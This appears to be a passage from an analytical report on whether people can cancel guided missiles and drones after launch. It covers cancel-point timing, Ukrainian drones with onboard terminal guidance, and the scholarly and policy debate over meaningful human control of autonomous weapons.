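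Wire guidance physically connects the gunner to the missile. The original American TOW anti-tank missile unspools two thin wires behind it. The gunner holds his crosshairs on the tank while the launcher measures how far the missile has strayed from his line of sight and sends corrections down the wires. If he moves the crosshairs to a bank of earth, the missile goes there. If the wires snap, it flies on without corrections. A submarine can also redirect many large torpedoes through a wire, though a torpedo that loses its wire may go on to search with its own sonar.

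Some drones now use a glass fibre in the same way. The fibre carries video back to the pilot and commands out to the drone, so the pilot can watch and steer almost until impact. Drone units in Ukraine have adopted it on a large scale, more to avoid jamming than to be able to cancel attacks.

### Limits that work without a person

Designers can also make a weapon stop by itself under conditions set before launch. A sensor-fused submunition that finds no matching target is meant to destroy itself. The radar-hunting Harpy can break off its attack if the enemy switches the radar off and, according to Bode and Watts, then goes back to circling. Other weapons can have a timer that disarms the warhead, or a boundary beyond which they may not attack. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy requires weapons to complete their attacks within the time and area their commanders intended. If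 they cannot, they must break off or obtain further instructions from the operator.

Time limits matter most for weapons that search. The HARM anti-radar missile flies for only a few minutes, whereas a Harpy can search for two and a half hours and cover about 480 kilometres, according to Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*. The manufacturer now claims the Harpy can search for nine hours. After that long, what the crew knew about the area at launch may be badly out of date. A one-hour limit would remove much of that risk, but the weapon would miss some targets.

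These limits end an attack automatically when the weapon fails to find what it was designed to look for, so they do not give a person a way to cancel it. If a bus stops beside the personnel carrier, the limits do not stop the missile, because the carrier still matches, the time has not expired and the missile is inside its area.

### The last cancel point

Even with a working link, there comes a moment after which a command can no longer change where the weapon strikes. That moment is the last cancel point. Before it, the operator must have seen the problem and decided what to do, so the distance that matters to people near the target is longer:

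distance = speed × (image delay + recognition + decision + command delay + turning time)

Take a missile flying at 250 metres a second, with a bus that appears when it is 1.25 kilometres from the target.

| Step | Time needed | Missile's distance from the target when the step begins |
|---|---|---|
| The image reaches the operator's screen | 0.5 s | 1,250 m |
| The operator recognises a bus | 1 s | 1,125 m |
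| The operator decides to cancel | 1 s | 875 m |
| The command reaches the missile | 0.5 s | 625 m |
| The missile turns far enough to miss | 2 s | 500 m |

The total is five seconds, or 1.25 kilometres. The last chance to cancel comes 2.5 seconds before impact, when the missile is 625 metres away, because a later command would not leave enough time to turn. Turning takes two seconds, assuming a sideways acceleration of 50 metres per second squared and a miss of 100 metres. A larger warhead requires a wider miss and therefore an earlier command.

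Each of these times can be much longer. If the operator has to wait 20 seconds for a commander's answer, the missile covers another 5 kilometres. In the first section's example, the drone operator noticed the bus 40 seconds before impact, so a crew with a link and the authority to use it would have had about 35 seconds to spare.

An order to disarm the warhead can come later than an order to turn away, because the missile does not have to change course. But a one-tonne missile flying at 250 metres a second still has 31 megajoules of kinetic energy, about as much as 7 kilograms of TNT releases, and there may be fuel left in its tank.

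The calculation also assumes that the operator can recognise a bus, or a person, from that far away. Suppose the missile sends video 1,280 pixels wide from a camera with a 40-degree field of view. At 1.25 kilometres the picture covers a stretch of ground 910 metres wide, and each pixel covers about 70 centimetres, so a person is less than one pixel wide. Zooming in tenfold would make the person about seven pixels wide, but it would also shrink the view to less than 90 metres. A bus driving towards the target at 15 metres a second would then enter the picture only three seconds before reaching the target, which is two seconds too late. A second camera on a drone nearby can solve this problem if its operator is in contact with the missile's operator.

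### Why many weapons have no cancel option

A link adds a receiver, an antenna, a power supply and encryption to the weapon, and the crew needs equipment at the other end. On a large missile this expense may be small compared with the rest. NAVAIR puts the cost of a Block V Tomahawk at about $3.64 million. When the Block IV entered service with its new link, a Navy official said the missile cost half as much as its predecessor, according to *Navy Accepts Tactical Tomahawk to Fleet*, a report from DVIDS, the American military's news service. The link would be a larger share of the expense for a shell that contains two small submunitions, each of which has to survive being fired from a gun.

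Time limits the option to cancel these weapons more than money does. A SADARM submunition searched for only a few seconds, and no operator could check video from each of a CBU-97's 40 Skeets in the moments before they fire. A useful cancel option would have to work on the whole shell or bomb before it opens, when nobody yet knows which vehicles the sensors will match.

Staying connected to the missile can also expose the crew. A TOW gunner has to remain in view of the tank until his missile arrives, which takes about 20 seconds at long range. The Javelin is "fire and forget", so a soldier can take cover as soon as he has fired, and this is one of the weapon's main attractions. Radio links have a similar drawback to the TOW's, because anyone with the right equipment can locate the transmitter.

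An enemy may also block the link or misuse it. Defense Update reports that testers attacked the Tomahawk's shipboard control system over computer networks to check that it could withstand such attacks. Brookings cites a United Nations study suggesting that a loitering munition could be fed false data and sent back to where it came from. For most purposes, an enemy would need only a forged cancel order, which would stop any weapon that accepted it. Designers can reduce the danger of false orders with encryption and codes, or remove it by building a weapon that accepts no orders after launch, though such a weapon may still follow a decoy.

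Jamming is the most common obstacle to cancelling an attack on today's battlefields. According to Brookings, human control is least practical where an enemy has cut communications, which is also where loitering munitions are most useful. A designer has to decide what the weapon does when it loses its link. It can abort the attack, which makes jamming a complete defence, or continue, which leaves the operator unable to cancel when they might want to.

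### Drones in Ukraine that finish the flight alone

Both sides in Ukraine have faced this choice thousands of times a day. Their most common strike weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers through its camera and crashes into the target. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) based on dozens of interviews, explains how pilots lose these drones. Russian units protect valuable equipment with small jammers that block radio signals within 200 to 300 metres. Hills and buildings also cut off the signal when a drone descends. In some newer drones, the dive itself can break the link. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* (2026) describes the Hornet, whose Starlink antenna can lose its satellites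 in a steep descent.

Ukrainian companies responded with software that steers the drone on its final approach. CSIS describes the VGI-9, one of the most widely used kits. The pilot enters a PIN code before the mission, so that an enemy who captures the drone cannot use its targeting functions. He flies it to the area by video while watching an indicator of interference. To cross a jammed zone, he sets the drone to hold its height, speed and direction until it is through. Once he has seen and confirmed a target, he switches on the lock, and the software flies the drone down to the chosen point. If the link still works, he can make small corrections, for example to hit the thinnest part of a tank's armour.

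A pilot who can make only small corrections, such as moving the point of impact from a tank's front to its rear, may not be able to wave the weapon off to spare a civilian car. Other systems leave the pilot more control. *LITAVR drone interceptors get terminal guidance system*, a 2026 report on the Ukrainian site Censor.net, describes a drone that hunts other drones and locks on from up to 2 kilometres away. After pressing the intercept button, its pilot can still control the thrust or blow the drone up remotely.

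Jamming brings forward the last point at which a pilot can cancel an attack, and a rough calculation shows by how much. CSIS reports signal delays of two to three seconds for FPV drones. With 2.5 seconds of delay, one second each for recognition and decision, and two for turning, the total is 6.5 seconds, or about 160 metres at 25 metres a second. A jammer at the target with a 300-metre radius blocks commands from 12 seconds before impact. To get a command through before then, the pilot must be reacting to something that happened when the drone was still about 410 metres away, more than 16 seconds before impact. He may still see civilians arrive after that, because the jammer is close to the drone's receiver and far from his own, so it can block his commands without blocking his picture.

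Locking on from further away helps the drone survive, but it also lengthens the time in which nobody may be able to stop it. CSIS says that the software could once recognise targets from 300 metres, and now manages about 1 kilometre in combat and 2 kilometres in good conditions. A drone flying at 25 metres a second covers those distances in 12, 40 and 80 seconds. A pilot who locks on from 2 kilometres and then loses the link is in nearly the same position as the missile crew in the first section, whose weapon flew for 100 seconds.

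The lock also depends on how the software interprets the pilot's mark. In the Reuters report *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), a pilot with the call sign Mex said the software's training had included cars and motorcycles, and that if he marked a point from 2 or 3 kilometres away, it would adjust to the vehicle. This improves his aim on an empty road, but on a busy one the software might settle on the wrong vehicle, and a pilot without a link could not correct it.

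Claims about how often these drones hit come mostly from people with a stake in them. CSIS's interviewees, who were officers and manufacturers, put the success rate at 10 to 20% without onboard guidance and 70 to 80% with it. CSIS calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, although the midpoints of the two ranges differ by a factor of five. In 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that most units hit with 30 to 50% of their drones, and new pilots with as few as 10%. The official also predicted about 80% with AI, The Christian Science Monitor reported, at least several months before CSIS published that figure as a result. If 80% is correct, the hit rate could have risen by a factor of anywhere from 1.6 to 8, depending on the starting point. The gain also depends on whether the figures count drones that failed before their pilots could lock on.

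The developers of TFL-1, a guidance module that costs $50 to $100, say it steers a drone through the last 400 to 500 metres even under heavy jamming, according to The Defense Post's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has held large trials in which each drone had to fly 2 kilometres and find a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away. Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* reports the ministry's claim that AI-guided strikes rose tenfold during 2026. That figure measures use, and it comes from a ministry that buys and promotes the drones.

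However, a Ukrainian drone operator called Bohdan told Euromaidan Press that the AI targeting his unit had tested was "still raw" and handled moving vehicles badly on rough ground. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. The same fault could have sent the Lancet into a house.

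Jamming has also pushed armies towards weapons that a person controls for longer. Jammers cannot cut the signal to fibre-optic drones, and *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that these now make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. A former chairman of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee told Euromaidan Press that Russia had done better with fibre than others had with AI targeting. The cable limits the drone's range and sometimes snags or breaks, but the pilot can turn the drone away from a target in the last seconds, which the pilot of a jammed drone with onboard guidance cannot do.

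Longer-range drones cannot easily trail a cable. Onboard targeting reached Ukraine's small drones in 2025 and its mid-range fixed-wing drones in 2026, according to the website Trench Art. In Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), the ministry says long-range drones switch from manual to autonomous control for the final approach. Ukraine maintains that a human must make every decision to strike, a rule that is easiest to apply when a pilot marks one vehicle on a screen. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026), an expert described a looser arrangement, in which the operator guides a drone to an area and, if contact fails, the drone searches for the target itself. The operator then loses the option to cancel before anyone has picked an individual target. The expert warned that after a drone has flown 200 kilometres alone,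 a fault could make it a danger to civilians or friendly troops.

### Nine weapons compared

The last column of the table gives the latest moment when a person can still change where the weapon strikes. For weapons with a link, the entries apply when the link is working, unless they mention jamming.

| Weapon | How the target is picked | Can someone cancel after launch? | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
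| Air-to-air missile, lock-on after launch | The pilot chooses an aircraft or group from radar data, and the seeker finds a match | Usually not | Launch |
| Sensor-fused submunition (BONUS) | The crew chooses a place and types of vehicle, and the sensor picks the vehicle | No, though it self-destructs if nothing matches | Launch |
| Laser-guided bomb | A soldier or aircrew marks a spot | Yes, by moving the spot | A few seconds before impact |
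| Tomahawk Block IV | Planners enter coordinates | Yes, by sending it elsewhere over a satellite link | Seconds before impact |
| Harop loitering munition | The operator picks it on video | Yes, by waving it off | The last seconds of the dive |
| Harpy loitering munition, original version | The sensor picks a radar within a set area | No, though it can break off if the radar goes silent | Launch |
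| FPV drone with onboard lock | The pilot marks it on video | On some models, while the link lasts | Often 200 to 300 m from the target, where jamming begins |
| Fibre-optic drone | The pilot steers to it by video | Yes, unless the fibre breaks | The last seconds before impact |
| Patriot in supervised mode | A computer applies pre-set rules to radar tracks | Yes, by holding fire or, where possible, destroying the interceptor | Interceptor launch, or seconds before it hits |

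## The view that a human decision at launch is enough

Launch is usually the last moment at which anyone can affect what an air-to-air missile or a sensor-fused shell hits. Some analysts find this acceptable because they hold that a person controls a weapon by deciding properly whether to fire it. The fullest statement of this view is *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015).

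They were responding to a campaign for "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British group named after the treaty article on weapons reviews, introduced the phrase in 2013. In May 2014 the idea became a major theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, where the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (unrelated to the ICRC) called for a way to abort any attack quickly.

### The comparison with projectiles

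Horowitz and Scharre reply that nobody who throws a stone or fires a catapult can stop the projectile afterwards. Armies have fought with such weapons for millennia, and hardly anyone has claimed that their users lacked control. A strict requirement that attacks can be cancelled after launch would outlaw whole classes of weapons, some as old as the sling.

They add that the phrase is supposed to identify what people might lose if machines took over targeting. A definition that describes a kind of control soldiers have rarely or never had cannot identify that loss. Governments would also be unlikely to adopt a definition that banned weapons already in uncontroversial use, some of which make civilian casualties less likely.

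This is a strong argument against requiring recall for every weapon. It is weaker against a narrower rule, such as one covering only new missiles with long flights. The history shows that people can control a weapon without being able to recall it, but not that they should go without recall when engineers could provide it. Horowitz and Scharre write that requirements to abort or retarget a launched weapon "lack feasibility and precedent in warfare". That claim was too broad even in 2015, since their earlier paper mentions that controllers can redirect the Tomahawk Block IV in flight.

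### Three conditions for control

To show what control requires, Horowitz and Scharre borrow an example from the campaigners. A person in a room presses a button whenever a light comes on, and each press fires a weapon. That person fires every shot but doesn't know what it will hit or why. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range also depends on what a computer shows him, but he combines it with what he knows about the situation and judges whether the shot is lawful. Neither can recall the shot, so the difference between them is the pilot's informed judgement.

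The authors then consider how infantry, pilots, ships' crews and air-defence operators use weapons today, and arrive at three conditions for meaningful human control:

- The operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful.
- The weapon's design and testing, and the operators' training, give them effective control over its use.

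The commander in the running example easily meets the condition about decisions because he studied the pictures and chose one vehicle. Other decisions made before launch can be much more like the example of the button and the light. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at the US Military Academy, cites accounts of Israeli operators in Gaza who spent about twenty seconds on each target proposed by a system called Lavender. Lavender recommended targets and did not guide weapons, but its operators also made a decision before each strike.

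The condition about information is more demanding. Because the commander cannot cancel the attack, he has to consider before firing what might be at the junction in 100 seconds, as well as what is there now. Suppose that a bus passes every ten minutes and that the seeker examines a circle of 1 square kilometre, which is about 1.1 kilometres across. A bus moving at 15 metres a second takes 75 seconds to cross the circle, so there is a one-in-eight chance that a bus is inside it at any moment. The commander can estimate this risk before firing and, if it is too high, wait for a bus to pass, move closer to shorten the flight, or use another weapon.

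Horowitz and Scharre do not say how small the risk must be. They ask for "adequate" information, a word they take from Article 36, and reject the robot arms control committee's demand that operators have full awareness of the target area. They allow operators to rely on other people's work, as long as they do not trust it blindly.

The drone operator's warning 60 seconds into the flight does not affect whether the crew meets these conditions. The crew exercised its control at launch, and if it did so properly, its inability to act on the warning is a misfortune rather than a failure of control. Gunners have never been able to stop an ordinary shell in flight, and over the same distance it would also be in the air for more than a minute. But in the past, gunners rarely had a drone over the target to tell them what was about to happen.

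The condition about testing and training might rule out some weapons already in use. SADARM, for example, failed its realistic test in 1998, but the Army still used it in Iraq. Seekers that rely on trained image recognition are harder to test, and the Pentagon's supervision of its AI projects is uneven. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO review of ten projects, including tools that identify targets automatically. Four of the ten officials surveyed said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the review was not specifically about homing weapons. Still, relying on a human decision at launch also means relying on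 testing, because nobody can correct the seeker's mistakes afterwards.

### "In the loop" with no way to stop

In the earlier paper, Scharre and Horowitz place the pilot who fires a fire-and-forget missile "in the loop" because he chose the target. In their scheme, the ability to intervene matters only when a weapon chooses its own targets, and it then distinguishes "on the loop" from "out of the loop".

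Some critics object that a seeker also selects a target. Scharre and Horowitz answer that if this made a weapon autonomous, autonomous weapons would have existed for nearly three-quarters of a century, and the debate about them would be "a lot of fuss for nothing". This is a good reason to use the word "autonomous" more narrowly, but it does not show that the pilot alone chooses the target when a seeker locks on after launch.

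Supporters of this view have a better argument: a homing missile's seeker searches only briefly and has a narrow field of view, so a crew that fired without a known target would probably waste the missile. They contrast this with the PMK-2, a sea mine in Russian and Chinese service that waits underwater and releases a homing torpedo when a ship passes. In their view, the mine in effect chooses its own targets. If a submarine captain fired a torpedo with the same seeker at a ship he had chosen, they would consider him in the loop.

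This view is right if the question is who chose the target. But it makes a weapon's classification depend on how people use it, which outsiders can't verify by examining the weapon. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. In a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said an operator still makes the final decision on each attack. Under the Pentagon's definitions, a change of procedure could make the drone autonomous without any change to its hardware.

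The argument from waste also weakens as weapons become cheaper and seekers gain range. A crew with one expensive missile has good reason to wait for a definite target, but a crew with hundreds of cheap drones, each able to recognise a vehicle from 2 kilometres away, loses little by sending one to search a road for targets.

Scharre and Horowitz say that a person chooses the target of a sensor-fused weapon, because the crew must know which group of vehicles it is attacking. Their argument is strong if every vehicle in the group is an enemy tank, because it makes no legal difference which tank each submunition hits. An artillery commander who shells a tank formation with ordinary ammunition doesn't choose which tank each shell hits either. Even Article 36, which wants human control over each individual attack, accepts that one attack may include several target objects.

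A real column may also include an ambulance or a surrendering crew, and the seeker cannot recognise either. Choosing the group counts as choosing each vehicle only if the firing crew has good reason to believe that everything there that matches the target profile is a lawful target. Scharre and Horowitz also overstate what crews must know, since the gunners who fired SADARM at radar fixes in Iraq were aiming at positions rather than vehicles they could see.

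### US policy: Directive 3000.09

American policy takes much the same view, partly because the same people helped to shape it. Scharre led the working group that drafted the original directive in 2012, according to the introduction to Scharre (2023), a commentary on the policy. The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023 with its core unchanged, according to a report by its own news service, Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). Horowitz was then director of the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The agreement between their papers and the policy is therefore not independent support for either.

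The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Because the definition depends on intent, a missile that hits a bus by mistake is still semi-autonomous if its users meant it to hit the carrier. The directive calls such a mistake an "unintended engagement".

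The directive calls for users of lock-on-after-launch missiles to maximize the probability that the search area contains only their chosen targets, but it sets no minimum probability. In the earlier calculation, a search area of 1 square kilometre had a 39% chance of containing another match. If no procedure could reduce that chance, the missile would apparently still qualify.

The classification affects how closely the Pentagon examines a weapon. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before the armed forces receive them. Semi-autonomous weapons need neither approval, but they still require testing, a legal review and trained operators.

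The directive requires a weapon that cannot stay within its limits to break off the attack or request input from its operator. A missile without a link to its operator cannot request input, so it has to end the attack itself. But a clock or navigation system cannot detect that a bus has arrived.

Another passage is harder to reconcile with missiles that nobody can stop. The directive applies the Pentagon's ethical principles to any AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and one principle calls for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Read literally, this would require a cancel option on any missile with a trained seeker. It could also mean that the armed forces must be able to withdraw a faulty type of missile from service, and the directive does not specify which meaning applies.

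According to Just Security, the update that the White House ordered in 2026 was still pending in late July, and the definitions may have changed since. The Pentagon had already revised its separate doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the version approved in April anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. Asked about it, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That would be true even of a missile that nobody can call back, if "in the loop" has the meaning Scharre and Horowitz give it.

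### The American position in Geneva

The United States has defended the same approach in the international talks on autonomous weapons. The Lieber Institute reports that more than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control at the March 2026 session. Some drafts applied it to a weapon's whole life, from design to use. The American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

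The proposed wording suits the view that a decision at launch is enough. Good faith and care describe how a person makes a decision, so a court could assess them as of the moment of firing. "Control" can also describe a continuing relationship between a person and a weapon, so a delegate could reasonably ask whether the person still has control after launch.

According to the Lieber Institute, American delegates regularly argue that existing law already demands human judgement on distinction, proportionality and precautions. They also argue that a fixed standard would handicap armed forces whose enemies ignore it, and that people remain accountable at every stage, from design to use. The "appropriate" amount of judgement depends on the weapon, the mission and the surroundings. A counter-drone system under attack might need less human involvement than a loitering munition over a city.

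One standard cannot easily fit both of those weapons, but the American standard is so flexible that it is hard to say what would breach it. The Lieber Institute interprets the directive as requiring commanders and operators to be able to intervene and override a weapon's functions when necessary. The directive's text is less demanding. It calls for clear procedures to activate and deactivate functions, and its definition of an autonomous weapon includes systems that an operator cannot override.

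### Jensen's reading of the precautions

Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, makes a legal argument that goes further than the American position. He maintains that the precautions in Article 57 require those who plan or decide on an attack to complete a particular analysis before using force, but do not require human judgement in targeting decisions. In his view, an autonomous system could carry out that analysis without meaningful human control, provided that its design and use allow it to comply with every precaution. He relies on a rigorous weapons review to establish whether it can.

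If Jensen is right, nobody in the missile crew has to judge the target again when the seeker switches on. But a seeker that compares heat readings with a stored pattern can't carry out the analysis he describes, because it doesn't weigh civilian harm against military advantage. For today's homing missiles, the argument still depends on the commander completing that analysis before launch. The article's duty to cancel an attack is another difficulty, because it may apply while the missile is in the air.

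The two positions also conflict on whether the law already requires human judgement when taking precautions. The United States argues that it does, so no new rule is needed, and Jensen argues that it does not. A government that used both arguments would have to explain which one it believes.

### What a thrown stone cannot reach

The main objection to the comparison with projectiles is that a stone cannot search for a target. Even if it misses, it lands near the path on which it was thrown and endangers whoever is there. A homing missile can turn away from the place where the crew aimed it and strike a vehicle that nobody in the crew has seen. The comparison works for the first 85 seconds of the flight in the example, but less well for the last 15, when the seeker is on.

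Scharre and Horowitz reply that guidance has increased human control over warfare. Armies that once bombed whole cities can now hit one building, or one floor of it, and some human rights groups have suggested that using unguided bombs in a city when guided ones are available could be a war crime. They are right about control, and this is the best argument for guided weapons in general. But buildings don't move, and many of the bombs that hit them fly to a location or a laser spot. The argument is weaker for a missile that homes on a signature, because it can be accurate and still hit the wrong vehicle.

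Unguided artillery offers a rough comparison. Suppose that half of a gun's shells land within 250 metres of the aim point at 30 kilometres, in the usual bell-shaped pattern. The crew would need to fire 25 shells for an even chance of landing one within 50 metres of the carrier, and about half of the shells would fall more than 250 metres away. The missile crew fires one warhead, so the missile is much safer for almost everyone living or travelling near the junction.

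The missile may not be safer than the shells for the passengers on a bus 500 metres down the road. The chance that at least one of the 25 shells lands within 50 metres of them is about 4%. The missile's danger to them is roughly the chance that its seeker locks onto the bus. If that chance is below 4%, the missile is safer for them too. If the carrier has driven away and the target profile is loose enough to include a bus, the chance could be close to 100%.

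Guidance therefore narrows where a weapon lands only if the seeker rarely picks the wrong object on a road with civilian traffic. The SADARM tests did not measure how often the seeker makes that error.

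## The view that a human must be able to stop the attack

If testing cannot guarantee that a seeker will pick the right vehicle, one remedy is to let a person turn the missile away. In May 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics, told the UN talks in Geneva that nobody has meaningful control of a weapon without such a means. ICRAC's *Technical statement by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control* (2014) sets three minimum conditions:

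- A commander or operator is fully aware of the situation in the target area, and can notice and react to anything that has changed since the planning of the attack.
- That person thinks actively about the attack, with enough time to consider what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what other harm may result.
- There is a means of suspending or aborting the attack rapidly.

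ICRAC asked for awareness because plans go out of date. Fighting often calls for last-minute changes, a machine cannot adapt to them predictably, and an enemy can trick it into firing at the wrong thing. ICRAC asked for time to deliberate because computers are better than people at quick reactions and dull routines, but not at judgement. It takes an experienced commander to decide whether civilian deaths would be excessive, or to make a justified decision not to fire. ICRAC gave no separate reason for requiring a means of aborting the attack, but the need follows from the condition on awareness, since noticing a change doesn't help someone who cannot act on it.

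In the running example, the missile crew fails ICRAC's conditions mainly because it has no means of aborting the attack. The drone operator sees the bus 40 seconds before impact, which gives the commander time to weigh the passengers' lives against one personnel carrier, but the missile has no link to receive an abort command. Those who think a decision at launch is enough would call this a misfortune, whereas by ICRAC's conditions the crew never had meaningful control of the missile.

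ICRAC did not apply its conditions as strictly as that suggests. It said that automatic guns such as the American Phalanx, which shoot down incoming shells and missiles, might be acceptable. These guns stay in a fixed place, civilians are rarely nearby, and people watch them constantly so they can shut them down quickly. But shutting down a gun doesn't recall the rounds it has already fired. ICRAC evidently accepted being able to stop only the next burst, at least where a burst lasts moments and the risk to civilians is very low. The comparison with stones and arrows is therefore a weaker objection to ICRAC's position than to a demand that every projectile be recallable.

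### Sharkey's five levels of control

ICRAC's chair, Noel Sharkey, later drew on psychology to explain why time to deliberate matters. His *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) contrasts slow, deliberate reasoning with the fast, automatic reasoning that people use to ride a bicycle. When people reason automatically, they suppress doubt, invent intentions, favour whatever a computer suggests and ignore missing evidence. For example, a man firing a rifle looks like a fighter to someone who hasn't noticed the wolf among his goats. Stress and hurry disrupt deliberate reasoning, so an operator under pressure is likely to rely on automatic reasoning.

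Sharkey devised a five-level scale for ranking how people and computers can share the work of an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini adopted it with small changes in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* Daniele Amoroso is a professor of international law, Guglielmo Tamburrini is a philosopher of science and technology, and both belong to ICRAC. The table shortens their wording of the levels.

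| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict | Amoroso and Tamburrini's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | The ideal | Required by default |
| L2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person has time to deliberate | Required by default |
| L3 | A program selects the target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable | Possible exception |
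| L4 | A program selects and attacks, and a supervisor can override it | Unacceptable | Possible exception, for defensive systems |
| L5 | A program selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Unacceptable | Incompatible with meaningful control |

Sharkey rejects L3 because of an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings on software for managing Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators who only had to approve it were significantly less accurate. He rejects L4 because the attack goes ahead unless somebody objects, which undermines the legal presumption that protects civilians in cases of doubt. In his scheme, a cancel option is necessary but not sufficient, because a person must also have chosen the target after deliberation.

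Amoroso and Tamburrini made small but important changes to Sharkey's levels. Sharkey's L1 includes a means of aborting the attack and the ability to react to changes. Their L1 requires only that a person select the target and start the attack, so a missile that nobody can stop may qualify. Their L4 is also easier to accept than his, because it describes a supervisor who keeps the power to override the weapon's choices, whereas Sharkey describes an operator with "restricted time to veto".

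### Control that varies with the target, the place and the task

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, argue that no single level of human control suits every weapon. They criticise the Dutch government for holding that commanders can exercise enough control at the planning stage. Control at that stage may be enough for a fixed target that planners know in advance. Where civilians are present, however, they argue that it separates a state's duty to take care of civilians from its power to influence what happens to them. But a ban on all autonomy would outlaw Phalanx and Israel's rocket interceptor, Iron Dome, whose lawfulness nobody has seriously challenged.

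The authors start from what human control is for. A person should be a safeguard against malfunctions that would kill civilians, should be someone whom a court can hold to account, and should take the decisions that affect people's lives, because a machine is not a moral agent. Rules in an "if–then" form would then fix the level of control for each kind of attack according to three sorts of facts:

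- **What** the weapon is for: attack or defence, a target planned in advance or one that turns up, and people and occupied vehicles or unoccupied objects.
- **Where** it operates: above all whether civilians or friendly forces are present, and how quickly the surroundings change.
- **How** it works: whether it can loiter, learns its decisions from data, or operates in a swarm, all of which make it harder to predict.

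One of their sample rules requires only a supervisor who can override the weapon (L4) if the weapon defends only against objects such as missiles and does so in a sufficiently orderly environment.

L1 and L2 are the default. States could allow lower levels only by international agreement and only for particular weapons and uses. One proposed use of L3 is against targets planned in advance, where the operator just has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. Another is for attacks on people or occupied vehicles in places without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert. A person's approval still matters there because somebody has to check whether the enemy is wounded or surrendering.

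Under the default, a weapon that nobody thought about when drafting the treaty must meet the strict standard until governments agree otherwise, so a state gains nothing by blocking agreement on an exception. This is a sensible way to deal with uncertainty, but it helps only once a treaty contains it, and the states most likely to want exceptions can decline to join.

### Gubrud on missiles that hunt for a "selected" target

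A strict rule achieves little if the definitions exempt most weapons. Gubrud (2015), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that American policy has this defect. The Pentagon classes a weapon as semi-autonomous only if an operator has selected its targets, and the 2012 directive defined "target selection" only as determining that an individual target or specific group is to be engaged. Gubrud pointed out that this leaves open how the operator must specify the target, whether by location, type, description or behaviour. It also allows selection before the weapon starts looking. A commander can therefore "select" a ship that no sensor is tracking and send a missile to hunt for it.

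His main example was the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, which was then entering production and due for deployment in 2018. A video from its maker, Lockheed Martin, showed the missile steering around unexpected threats, searching for an enemy fleet, identifying one ship among several and planning its final approach, all without contact with any person. The Pentagon confirmed to a New York Times reporter that it classed the missile as semi-autonomous, which exempted it from review by senior officials.

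Scharre and Horowitz prefer to reserve the word "decision" for what the human does. Gubrud replied that this hides a step. The missile has only a description of the ship the commander chose, and its computers must judge, without certainty, whether its sensor readings match that description. The missile therefore makes the final judgement about which ship is the chosen one, after launch.

Gubrud proposed calling a weapon autonomous whenever it can complete an attack without further human intervention. Hitting the target its users intended shows only that the weapon has worked properly so far. This definition includes any missile whose seeker is out of range of the target at launch, such as the one in the running example.

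Gubrud is right about where the last judgement takes place, as the bus in the running example shows. But his definition is too broad to be useful by itself. Artillery shells and satellite-guided bombs also complete their attacks without further intervention, though he would leave weapons that fly to coordinates outside the treaty. The treaty would therefore depend mostly on a list of what to ban, restrict or exempt, and he accepted that governments would have to bargain over it.

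### What the campaign groups asked for in 2026

The campaign groups pressed for both a broad definition and a duty to keep some means of stopping a weapon. In September 2026 Bonnie Docherty, speaking for Human Rights Watch at the expert talks in Geneva, asked governments to keep the draft text's paragraph on human judgement and control (*Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). That paragraph calls for a responsible chain of command, limits on target types and on the time, area and scale of operations, and assurance that only a person can change a weapon's targets or mission. It also requires the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

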